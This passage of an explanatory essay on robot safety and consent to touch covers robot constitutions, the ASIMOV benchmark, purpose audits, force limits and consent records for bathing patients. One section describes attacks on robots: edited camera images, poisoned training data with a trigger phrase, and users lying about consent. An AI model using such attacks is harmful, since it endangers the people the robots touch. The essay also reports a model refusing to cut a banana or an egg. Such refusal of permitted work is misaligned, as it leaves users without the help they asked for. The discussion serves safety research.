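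Two of the method's assumptions would be harder to satisfy with touch. The guarantee assumes that new information never makes the robot's current position unsafe, but current contact becomes impermissible as soon as the person says "stop". The method also assumes that standing still is always an acceptable command, but a robot that stands still while gripping a resident keeps holding on to them.

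### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Some engineers give the model written principles instead of only having it mark regions on a map. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call these principles a *robot constitution*. The model receives the constitution and an image or description of the situation, and must determine whether a proposed instruction violates the constitution.

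The team at Google DeepMind generated many of its constitutions from pictures. An AI model suggested how to make an ordinary scene more dangerous, and an image generator made the change. The first model then invented several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. In one example, the new picture shows a chainsaw on a table. Grasping it to cut the table's leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing away dinner. The example has the same structure as the four pairs, although the contact is with a table.

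Software then merged the rules and amended them. A model would generate a case in which a rule gave the wrong answer, rewrite the rule to cover it, and repeat. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, which could rule out life-saving surgery. An amendment about minimising harm lets the robot operate. But the amended law addresses only harm, so it could also allow the operation on a patient who had refused it.

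The team's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models judge instructions as people do. Its questions come from the altered pictures, from American hospital reports of injuries, and from ethical dilemmas, some of them based on science fiction. The test set contains 2,273 instructions, and people had labelled 1,140 of them. In a second version of the test, the team told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. The following scores are the percentages of answers that agreed with the human labels, all with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

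| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Do what a good person would do", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the normal test, the constitutions helped only a little, and a very short one did slightly better than one with almost 300,000 characters. The comparison also favours constitutions, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. The long constitution made much more difference when the model's own values were unreliable. Ten rounds of amending lowered the average score for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%, so amending didn't always help. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones would probably score higher.

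In a live video test, the model allowed someone to use a knife on a banana but not on a hand. In another trial, it refused to let the user cut a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count this objection as a moral disagreement, not an error.

The generated rules do mention consent. One constitution has a rule to "obtain consent before performing any actions", and another has a rule against making assumptions about consent. Read literally, the first rule would stop a robot from catching someone who slips. It also lacks the temporal rule's "since", so consent given on Monday would still satisfy it after the client refused on Tuesday.

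The benchmark provides little evidence of whether the models can apply such rules. The team introduces it with examples that mostly concern hazards, such as vegetable slicers, wet floors, lawnmowers and a chair used to reach a high shelf, where the question is usually whether someone will get hurt. The full collection of nearly three million generated instructions may include cases of touch or restraint, but the team doesn't report scores for them, so we can infer little from an overall score of 88% about how often a model would recognise an unlawful hold. The labels also record what people in general find desirable, which can differ from what the person on the bed has agreed to.

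### Purpose as part of a plan

A constitution can forbid "touching a patient except for a medical purpose", but a robot still needs a way to determine the purpose of a touch. Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing worked on a similar problem in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). If a hospital promises to use patients' records only for treatment, an auditor who sees that an employee opened a record needs to know why.

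They answer that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. They describe the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the likely results of those actions. The purpose determines how the results are scored. A computer can then find the plans with the highest expected score, leaving out steps that contribute nothing. If the employee's actions don't fit any of these plans, the auditor has evidence that the actions were not for treatment.

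Palpation can be modelled in the same way. A good plan for finding the cause of stomach pain might be to ask where it hurts, press lightly on each part of the abdomen, press more deeply where this could help, and use the findings to choose a test or treatment. Once the examiner has learned all that pressing can reveal, another press causes discomfort without improving the diagnosis, so it isn't part of any best plan for diagnosis. An impostor reveals himself if he keeps pressing after that point or never uses what he finds.

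This method can also use facts that a film of the movement would not show. Ian Paterson's operations might have fitted a plan for treating cancer, but his patients' test results did not show cancer. When the model includes those results, removing a healthy breast does not fit any good treatment plan. If Paterson had also falsified the results, he would have misled the auditor along with the patients.

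The method fails when two purposes lead to the same plan. Suppose the impostor wants to touch the patient and knows he can avoid being caught only by behaving exactly like a doctor. His best plan then includes the same questions, presses and notes as the best plan for diagnosis, so any record of his behaviour, however detailed, fits both purposes. An audit can therefore sometimes rule a purpose out, but it can't establish that the permitted purpose was the real one.

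The test can also be unfair to honest people. A nervous trainee may press the same spot three times because she is unsure what she felt, and a computer that checks for perfect planning could flag her as an impostor. An auditor can allow for ordinary mistakes, but that also makes a careful impostor harder to catch.

A robot can apply the idea before it touches anyone. If a user asks it to palpate a patient, it could require the rest of a medical plan, such as a complaint to investigate, a clinician who will receive the findings and a record to put them in. Someone with no use for the findings would have to invent these. This makes abuse harder even though the robot can't read the user's mind.

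### Misreadings, lies and learned judges

All of these methods shift the difficulty from writing the rule to getting its facts right. A robot can misread those facts by accident, as CORE did with the wet floor sign, or because someone has tampered with its data. Sinha and colleagues describe how an attacker could edit warning signs out of a robot's camera images. An attacker could also plant a trigger phrase in a model's training data, so that an innocent-looking instruction containing the phrase switches off safe behaviour.

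Users can also lie. Sermanet and colleagues mention a robot that is told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. If the robot knows only what the user tells it, they say, no constitution can help. A user who types "the woman in the chair has agreed to this" creates the same problem. The robot needs to confirm this with her or check a record that the user can't alter.

Having a second model check the first one's instructions can help when the first has been tricked. The DeepMind team tried this with seven dangerous driving instructions from an earlier attack on AI-controlled vehicles. Without extra help, the checker caught five of the seven. It caught all seven when the team asked it to reason through examples first and warned it that the situation was real. With one constitution, it caught all seven without either of these prompts. But every instruction in the test was dangerous, so a checker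 that rejected everything would also have caught all seven. The test doesn't measure how often the checker would stop a legitimate examination.

More generally, a rule that depends on the situation relies on a learned model's judgment where engineers used to have a provable bound. The mathematics of a control barrier function still holds in CORE, but it only guarantees that the robot stays inside the area the model marked as safe, even if the model marked the wrong area. Engineers can test a force limit with a spring and a gauge, but they can only estimate how often a model misjudges consent by trying it on many cases.

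Showing that a system rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. If it makes none in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score in 30 trials, the number of unsafe runs in CORE's simulation, would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. To show that a robot wrongly restrains people less than once in 100,000 contacts, its makers would need about 300,000 trials without a mistake, on cases similar to those it will encounter in use.

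### Hard limits underneath

These doubts are a reason to keep fixed limits on force beneath any contextual rule. The contextual rule determines whether the robot may touch someone and for what purpose, while the fixed limits cap the force regardless. PrioriTouch's limits for each body part could serve as some of these caps. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reach the robot's body, but they have not built the complete system.

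The two layers can't fully make up for each other's failures. The lower layer can prevent injuries, but adding more force sensors to it wouldn't reduce the number of people massaged without their agreement. Reducing that number would take better judgement about consent, or a person who checks before the robot starts.

The layers also have to work at the same speed or allow for the difference. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatched timing between a high-level planner and a low-level controller can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. CORE's model takes about 4.4 seconds to interpret a scene, while its controller acts ten times a second. A robot giving 110 chest compressions a minute would deliver eight more in those 4.4 seconds. A stop button, or a simple detector for the word "stop", should therefore act directly on the controller without waiting for the model. The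 controller also needs its own safe way to end each contact, such as lifting off a chest or lowering a resident into a chair.

The action the upper layer approves can also differ from the one the lower layer carries out. The upper layer may approve "steady the resident" while the controller below it holds her arm at a fixed point as she tries to leave. A model that checks only the wording of the plan would miss this, so it should also receive the measured forces and the duration of the hold.

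The fixed limit has to be high enough for the most forceful contact the robot may need to make. A robot that gives both massages and chest compressions would need a limit of perhaps 600 N on the chest, and a single misjudgement could then expose a massage client to that force. Using two machines would be safer, as would requiring a person to fit a special tool before the robot can give compressions. A massage pad that collapses at 150 N would protect the client even if the software wrongly detected cardiac arrest.

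## How could a robot establish consent and notice when it ends?

A robot can easily store a yes or a no for each part of someone's body, but it is harder for it to decide whether a nod meant yes, what the yes covered and whether it still holds ten minutes later. *Privacy*, a guide for robot designers from the HRI Value Compass, notes that consent to a robot is rarely a single clear event, because it is spread over time, situations and people. A robot that touches people therefore has to obtain consent, store it in a form that software can check, and keep it current.

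### Consent as permission to break a norm

In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) proposed that human-robot interaction researchers study consent as a subject in its own right. Experiments had shown that people generally prefer robots to approach them from the front, but people wouldn't object to a robot that came from behind to push them out of the way of a car. Sarathy and colleagues explain such exceptions through consent, which can permit an act that would otherwise break a norm, whether the law of battery or a custom about when a waiter may take someone's plate.

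The five kinds of consent come from the law of intentional torts, under which people can claim damages for deliberate wrongs. The right-hand column gives examples involving a patient in a hospital bathroom.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing, and puts this into words or shows it by what they do | She holds out her arm to be washed |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but the other party reasonably believes they are | She says yes out of politeness and gives no sign of minding |
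| Presumed | The person has not agreed, but the other party reasonably believes they would if asked | The robot catches her as she slips |
| Constructive | The law permits a minor, justified act even if the person objects | Staff make her wait while they sweep up broken glass |
| Reluctant | The person goes along with something they would rather avoid | She says "if you must" and turns her face to the wall |

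On this account, actual consent is a state of mind, so a robot can only have evidence of it. If the evidence is misleading, the robot has apparent consent at best. Sarathy and colleagues say that apparent consent permits an act that is still morally wrong.

An example of reluctant consent is a taxi passenger who says nothing when the driver goes through a part of town she associates with a past trauma. Her silence may legally count as consent, but a considerate driver who noticed her discomfort would offer another route. A robot could similarly offer to fetch a nurse when a patient turns her face to the wall. Constructive consent is more dangerous to automate because it allows someone to override a spoken refusal, so it would be safer to leave those decisions to people.

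Sarathy and colleagues also ask how specific a robot's requests for permission should be. Asking before every joint movement would be unbearable, but permission for a whole job can be too broad. In their example, a hospital cleaner may clear away a patient's empty food containers but should leave the greeting cards beside them. For a robot giving a bath, asking permission to wash the left arm seems about right.

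Another proposal is that robots should be able to suppress automatic behaviour when consent changes. For example, a controller that keeps a cloth pressed against a patient's skin with a force of 2 N will follow her arm if it moves away, because the force drops as the arm retreats. It will do this even if she is pulling away because she wants the robot to stop. Software that registers her refusal therefore has to switch off that controller as well as cancel the next stroke.

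### Proposals for representing consent

Singh (2022) argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that AI systems that make their own decisions need consent because they don't know other people's values and interests. He lists nine criteria for valid consent. A robot could check some of them, such as whether the person communicated their consent and whether they are old enough. Its makers can try to meet another: the party seeking consent must not mislead the person giving it. The other six are much harder to check, since they require the person to be free from coercion, mentally fit, attentive, correctly and fully informed, and not under the other party's power, and to intend to consent.

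*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) defines a consent as two agents, a set of norms, a stated goal and an action. The norms must include at least one authorisation, which sets the conditions for the action, and one commitment, which obliges the recipient to bring about the goal. A bathing robot, for example, would have permission to wipe an arm and a duty to get it clean. The consent ends when it expires, when someone withdraws it, when the goal is achieved, or when someone violates one of its norms. Ending at the goal is useful because the robot no longer has permission to wipe the arm once it is clean, even if the agreed time isn't over.

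*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) covers robots that pass jobs to other robots. Its consent record lists the person who consents, the actions, the places or parts of the body, the period, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on, which by default it may not. The record has no field for purpose, so a robot using it would need something like Apeiron's stated goal to tell a real examination from a sham one.

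Haklidir also proposes a score for deciding when to ask again:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A.

IR is how irreversible the action is, Δt how much time has passed since the person consented, D how many times robots have passed the job on, and A how ambiguous the original permission was. Each is rated from 0 to 1, and the four weights add up to 1. In his example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later a third robot is about to give her medicine. He rates the irreversibility at 0.6 with a weight of 0.4, so it adds 0.24 to the score. The other three each have a weight of 0.2, so the delay (rated 0.375) adds 0.075, the handovers (0.6) add 0.12 and the ambiguity (0.3) adds 0.06.

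The total of 0.495 is above Haklidir's threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks again. If no time had passed, the score would have been 0.42 and the robot wouldn't have asked, although "daily care" would have been just as vague. Haklidir also separately checks whether the permission covers medicine at all, and this check seems more important than the score. He acknowledges that the weights and threshold need testing.

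He requires the robot to ask again for the most irreversible actions, whatever the score, and he counts physical contact with a vulnerable person among them. Nobody can undo an unwanted touch, but a bath involves hundreds of strokes, so the rule is workable only if one answer can cover a series of them.

Rosén and Geiskkovitch (2025) introduced the RoboConsent framework in *Reimagining Informed Consent in Human-Robot Interaction* because they think ordinary consent procedures overlook the social and psychological effects of robots. People may expect too much of a human-like machine and then trust it too far. Rosén was applying the framework in empirical settings in November 2025, according to Kataoka's *Rethinking trust and consent in human-robot interactions* (2025).

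None of these proposals is yet a tested system for consent to touch. Apeiron's comparison with people's intuitions about consent was still only planned in 2025, and Haklidir's scenarios are thought experiments. PrioriTouch washed real people and adjusted its force in response to their complaints, but they had already agreed to the trial.

### A consent record for a bath

Suppose a hospital robot washes patients in bed with a soft cloth, raises their arms and legs to reach underneath, and can lift them onto a shower chair. One patient is recovering from a hip operation. She is alert, can speak and has agreed to try the robot. Her record might look like this:

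| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who consents | The patient, for herself |
| Who may touch her | This robot, under its own software; no remote operator or other robot |
| Body regions | Arms, back, lower legs and feet |
| Contact | Wiping with a wet cloth; holding a wrist or ankle to raise a limb |
| Purpose | Washing |
| Exclusions | Left shoulder, which is sore |
| Conditions | Door closed, nurse within call |
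| Until when | 9.30 today, or when each part is clean |
| Evidence | What the robot asked, what she answered and when |

A new purpose requires new permission even if the movement stays the same. A patient's permission for the robot to wash her calf doesn't cover pressing it at a doctor's request to look for a blood clot.

A nurse or the robot can explain the whole bath at the start, but agreeing to the plan shouldn't activate every entry at once. The robot asks "May I wash your right arm?" before it reaches for her, and asks again at each new region. With eight regions and three kinds of contact, asking one short question per region that also mentions any lifting takes eight questions, rather than the 24 needed to ask about every combination separately.

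The robot should ask before touching her, because touch itself can make people more compliant. It should ask quietly, because a sudden voice may have startled the students in the Cody experiment.

The patient can give permission by saying yes or by holding out her right arm in answer to the question. Sarathy and colleagues describe a head waiter who walks up to a guest and says "May I?" The guest extends his arms, agreeing to have his coat taken but not to be searched. Similarly, a patient who holds out her arm has not agreed to be touched on her back. Silence, lying still, and a yes from somebody else in the room don't count as permission. Once she has agreed, the robot can say "right arm, then" so that she can correct a misunderstanding before the cloth touches her.

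### Words, flinches and conflicting signals

Sarathy and colleagues distinguish five kinds of cue, which should have different effects on the record:

| Cue | What the patient says | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | "Yes, do my arm" | Activates the entry for that arm and starts |
| Denying | "Not my back" | Leaves her back alone and doesn't press her |
| Withholding | "Not yet" | Waits, and asks again later |
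| Revoking | "Stop, I've had enough" | Cancels every entry and ends the contact |
| Conditional | "Only while the nurse is here" | Continues only as long as the nurse stays |

A flinch doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because the water may just be cold. Suppose that she wants the robot to stop during one stroke in 20, that she then flinches 60% of the time, and that she also flinches during 10% of the other strokes. These figures are invented. The probability that a flinch means "stop" is then

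(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Most flinches would not be refusals, but the robot should still pause after one. A needless pause takes a few seconds, and pausing is the better choice as long as washing a person against her will is at least 3.2 times as bad as pausing needlessly. The robot should therefore have a *suspended* state between permission and refusal. In this state, it lifts the cloth and asks whether to carry on. If she says yes, it resumes without going through the whole plan again.

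When she doesn't flinch, there is still about a 2% chance that she wants the contact to stop. Some people put up with things they dislike, so the robot can't treat a lack of resistance as continuing consent. This is another reason for it to ask at each new region of her body.

Pulling away is stronger evidence than flinching that a person has withdrawn consent. If she draws her arm back while the robot holds her wrist, the robot should open its hand and not resist, as long as her arm won't drop onto something hard. It can ask questions after it lets go.

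A patient's words and movements can conflict, as when she says "carry on" while pulling her arm away. A robot that always followed her words would ignore the discomfort of patients who are too polite to complain, but if it always followed her movements, someone with a tremor might never get washed. A reasonable rule is for the robot to pause at any sign of refusal and resume only after clear words or an agreed signal. If she says yes and then pulls away again, the robot stops washing and calls a nurse.

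A patient whose arm often jerks can tell the robot in advance not to treat the jerks as refusal. This instruction should come from her, because staff in a hurry could otherwise use it to make the robot ignore her when she moves her arm to refuse. If a nurse says "keep going" and the patient says "stop", the robot stops. It will also stop by mistake when someone on television says "stop", but the only harm is a delay to the bath.

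### Stopping while someone is half lifted

A patient who says "stop" may want the robot to freeze, let go or put her down. When a cloth is resting on her arm, these responses hardly differ. When the robot has lifted her 60 cm above the bed, freezing leaves her hanging in its arms, which may be what she objects to. Letting go would drop her onto the mattress at about 3.4 metres per second, or onto the floor at a higher speed if the robot has already moved her past the edge of the bed.

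The robot therefore has to put her down, which means touching her after she has withdrawn consent. At 5 cm per second, lowering her takes 12 seconds. She should know this before the lift starts, so the robot can tell her, "If you say stop, I'll put you down straight away, which takes about twelve seconds." If she agrees to the lift on those terms, she has also agreed to being lowered, and the robot's duty not to drop her would justify it in any case.

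This exception has to be narrow, or the robot could use it to finish the bath. The robot may make only the movements needed to end the contact safely. It should head for whichever safe surface it can reach soonest, even if that is the bed and the plan was to use the chair. It must not wipe her back on the way down. If she says a strap is hurting her, it should ease the strap as far as it safely can while lowering her.

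In Apeiron's model, violating a norm also ends the consent. If the robot brushed the patient's sore shoulder while holding her in the air, its permission to hold her would end immediately. An engineer using such a model would have to store the robot's duty to put her down separately from its permission to hold her, so that the duty remains when the permission ends.

Even if she doesn't fall, a patient who says "stop" during a bath with soap on her arms may be cold and itchy a minute later. She has withdrawn permission for the robot to rinse her, even though Apeiron's commitment to the goal might seem to require it. The robot can offer her a towel or call someone, and leave the choice to her.

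### Dementia, relatives and patients who cannot speak

Suppose another patient has dementia. Five minutes after agreeing to the bath, she has forgotten the conversation and sees a machine reaching for her. Her agreement was recorded, but playing the recording back to her as proof would be cruel. If she can make the decision but soon forgets it, the robot has to ask much more often, and a nurse may need to stay beside her.

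If the woman being washed can't understand the decision even when someone explains it, her yes isn't valid consent. Staff may still be allowed to wash her in her best interests, but the record should name the person who decided this, give the reasons and a review date, and not describe the decision as her consent. The robot should still stop when she cries out, so that a person can decide whether washing her is worth upsetting her or whether to try again after lunch.

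A daughter may tell the robot, "Mum loves baths, go ahead." In England, a relative has no general power to consent for an adult, though a court or the patient herself may have given someone that authority. But the daughter may know that her mother hates water on her face. The robot could use what the daughter says to rule out some contact temporarily, but not to permit any. If the mother can decide for herself, she can lift the restriction.

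Someone who has lost her speech after a stroke may still understand everything. She and a therapist can agree on signals, such as one blink for yes and two for no, and test them with yes-or-no questions whose answers the therapist knows. Somebody answering at random would get all five of five questions right about 3% of the time, and all ten of ten about 0.1% of the time. If she is also paralysed, she can't flinch or pull away, so the robot has to keep asking and treat a missing answer as a no.

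When someone suddenly falls, a robot has no time to ask for consent. The first patient's record doesn't mention her waist, but if she slips beside the shower chair, the robot may have to catch her there. Presumed consent covers this, and the legal rules on emergencies are consistent with it. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether robots should ever presume consent and, if so, whether only for a few specifically designed behaviours. Catching a falling person is a good candidate. Once she is steady, the presumption ends, and the robot should let go or ask whether she still wants support.

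A hospital can often avoid presuming consent by asking earlier. Asking "If you slip, may I catch you round the waist?" before a bath takes a few seconds. If the patient says no, staff can arrange another way to keep her safe, or wash her in bed.

### Is consent the right concept?

Some critics doubt that a better record would solve the main problem. Lintvedt (2024) argues in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* that robotics researchers use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and focus on personal data, although a robot's body also intrudes on people's physical privacy. Her earlier slides, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction* (2022), link to a news report about a chess robot in Moscow that grabbed and broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger, an injury that a data-processing consent form would not have prevented.

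Lintvedt also argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be "hard, if not impossible, to obtain", because people can't easily understand what a robot can do or is meant to do. She says that in many cases people could give only a simple yes or no, which would not be truly informed or free. She therefore questions whether consent is an appropriate concept for human-robot interaction.

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) add that information may not help even when people understand it. Social robots use faces, voices and gestures to trigger instincts that people can't simply switch off. In one experiment they cite, a robot told participants to continue a tedious task whenever they tried to quit. Almost half obeyed, even though the experimenters had told them they could leave at any time. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond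 to anything unexpected. In other experiments, people followed a robot's bad directions during an evacuation, or poured orange juice over a plant because a robot told them to.

Narrower permissions answer part of Lintvedt's objection. To decide whether a robot may wash her arm, a patient needs to know what will touch her, where and why, what could go wrong, who can see the camera images, and how to make the robot stop. She doesn't need to know how its neural network works, just as she doesn't need to know how an anaesthetic acts on the brain. She would need to know much more to give an open-ended agreement to "robotic care". But the hospital still has to know what the robot might do, and with a learned policy the hospital may not know this well enough to tell her.

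Narrow questions don't protect her from pressure, though, and a friendly robot can wear her down by asking again. The robot in the obedience experiment kept urging people to continue after they tried to leave. A bathing robot should instead take the first no as final for that part of the bath, without asking "Are you sure?" or looking disappointed.

To address this problem, Berzuk and colleagues propose that designers reduce the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and avoid influencing people's decision to interact with it. For example, a bathing robot could be a plain machine without a face. If it has a face, it shouldn't turn its eyes away from an undressed patient while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps filming. Berzuk and colleagues concede that such measures only reduce the problem, because social robots always mislead people to some extent. A bathing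 robot has less need to be social than a companion robot, so its designers can reduce the problem further.

Berzuk and colleagues call keeping a human in the loop an oversimplified solution, since people tend to defer to machines. A nurse who approves 40 baths a day on a screen may soon stop reading the requests. She can contribute more by doing what the robot can't, such as judging whether a patient is able to decide, or asking the patient about the robot when it isn't in the room. She also needs the time and authority to cancel a bath.

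Singh warns that organisations can misuse consent to absolve themselves of responsibility. A patient's consent permits the wash, but it doesn't excuse the hospital for using a robot that scalds her. Her consent also isn't very free if no nurse is available and she would otherwise stay dirty. A hospital that wants to rely on her consent therefore has to offer her another way to get washed.

Lintvedt may be right that some patients can't give valid consent to a robot, and a hospital may then have to justify the contact differently or not use the robot. The robot should still ask, because even a patient who knows too little about it to give informed consent is entitled to refuse its touch.
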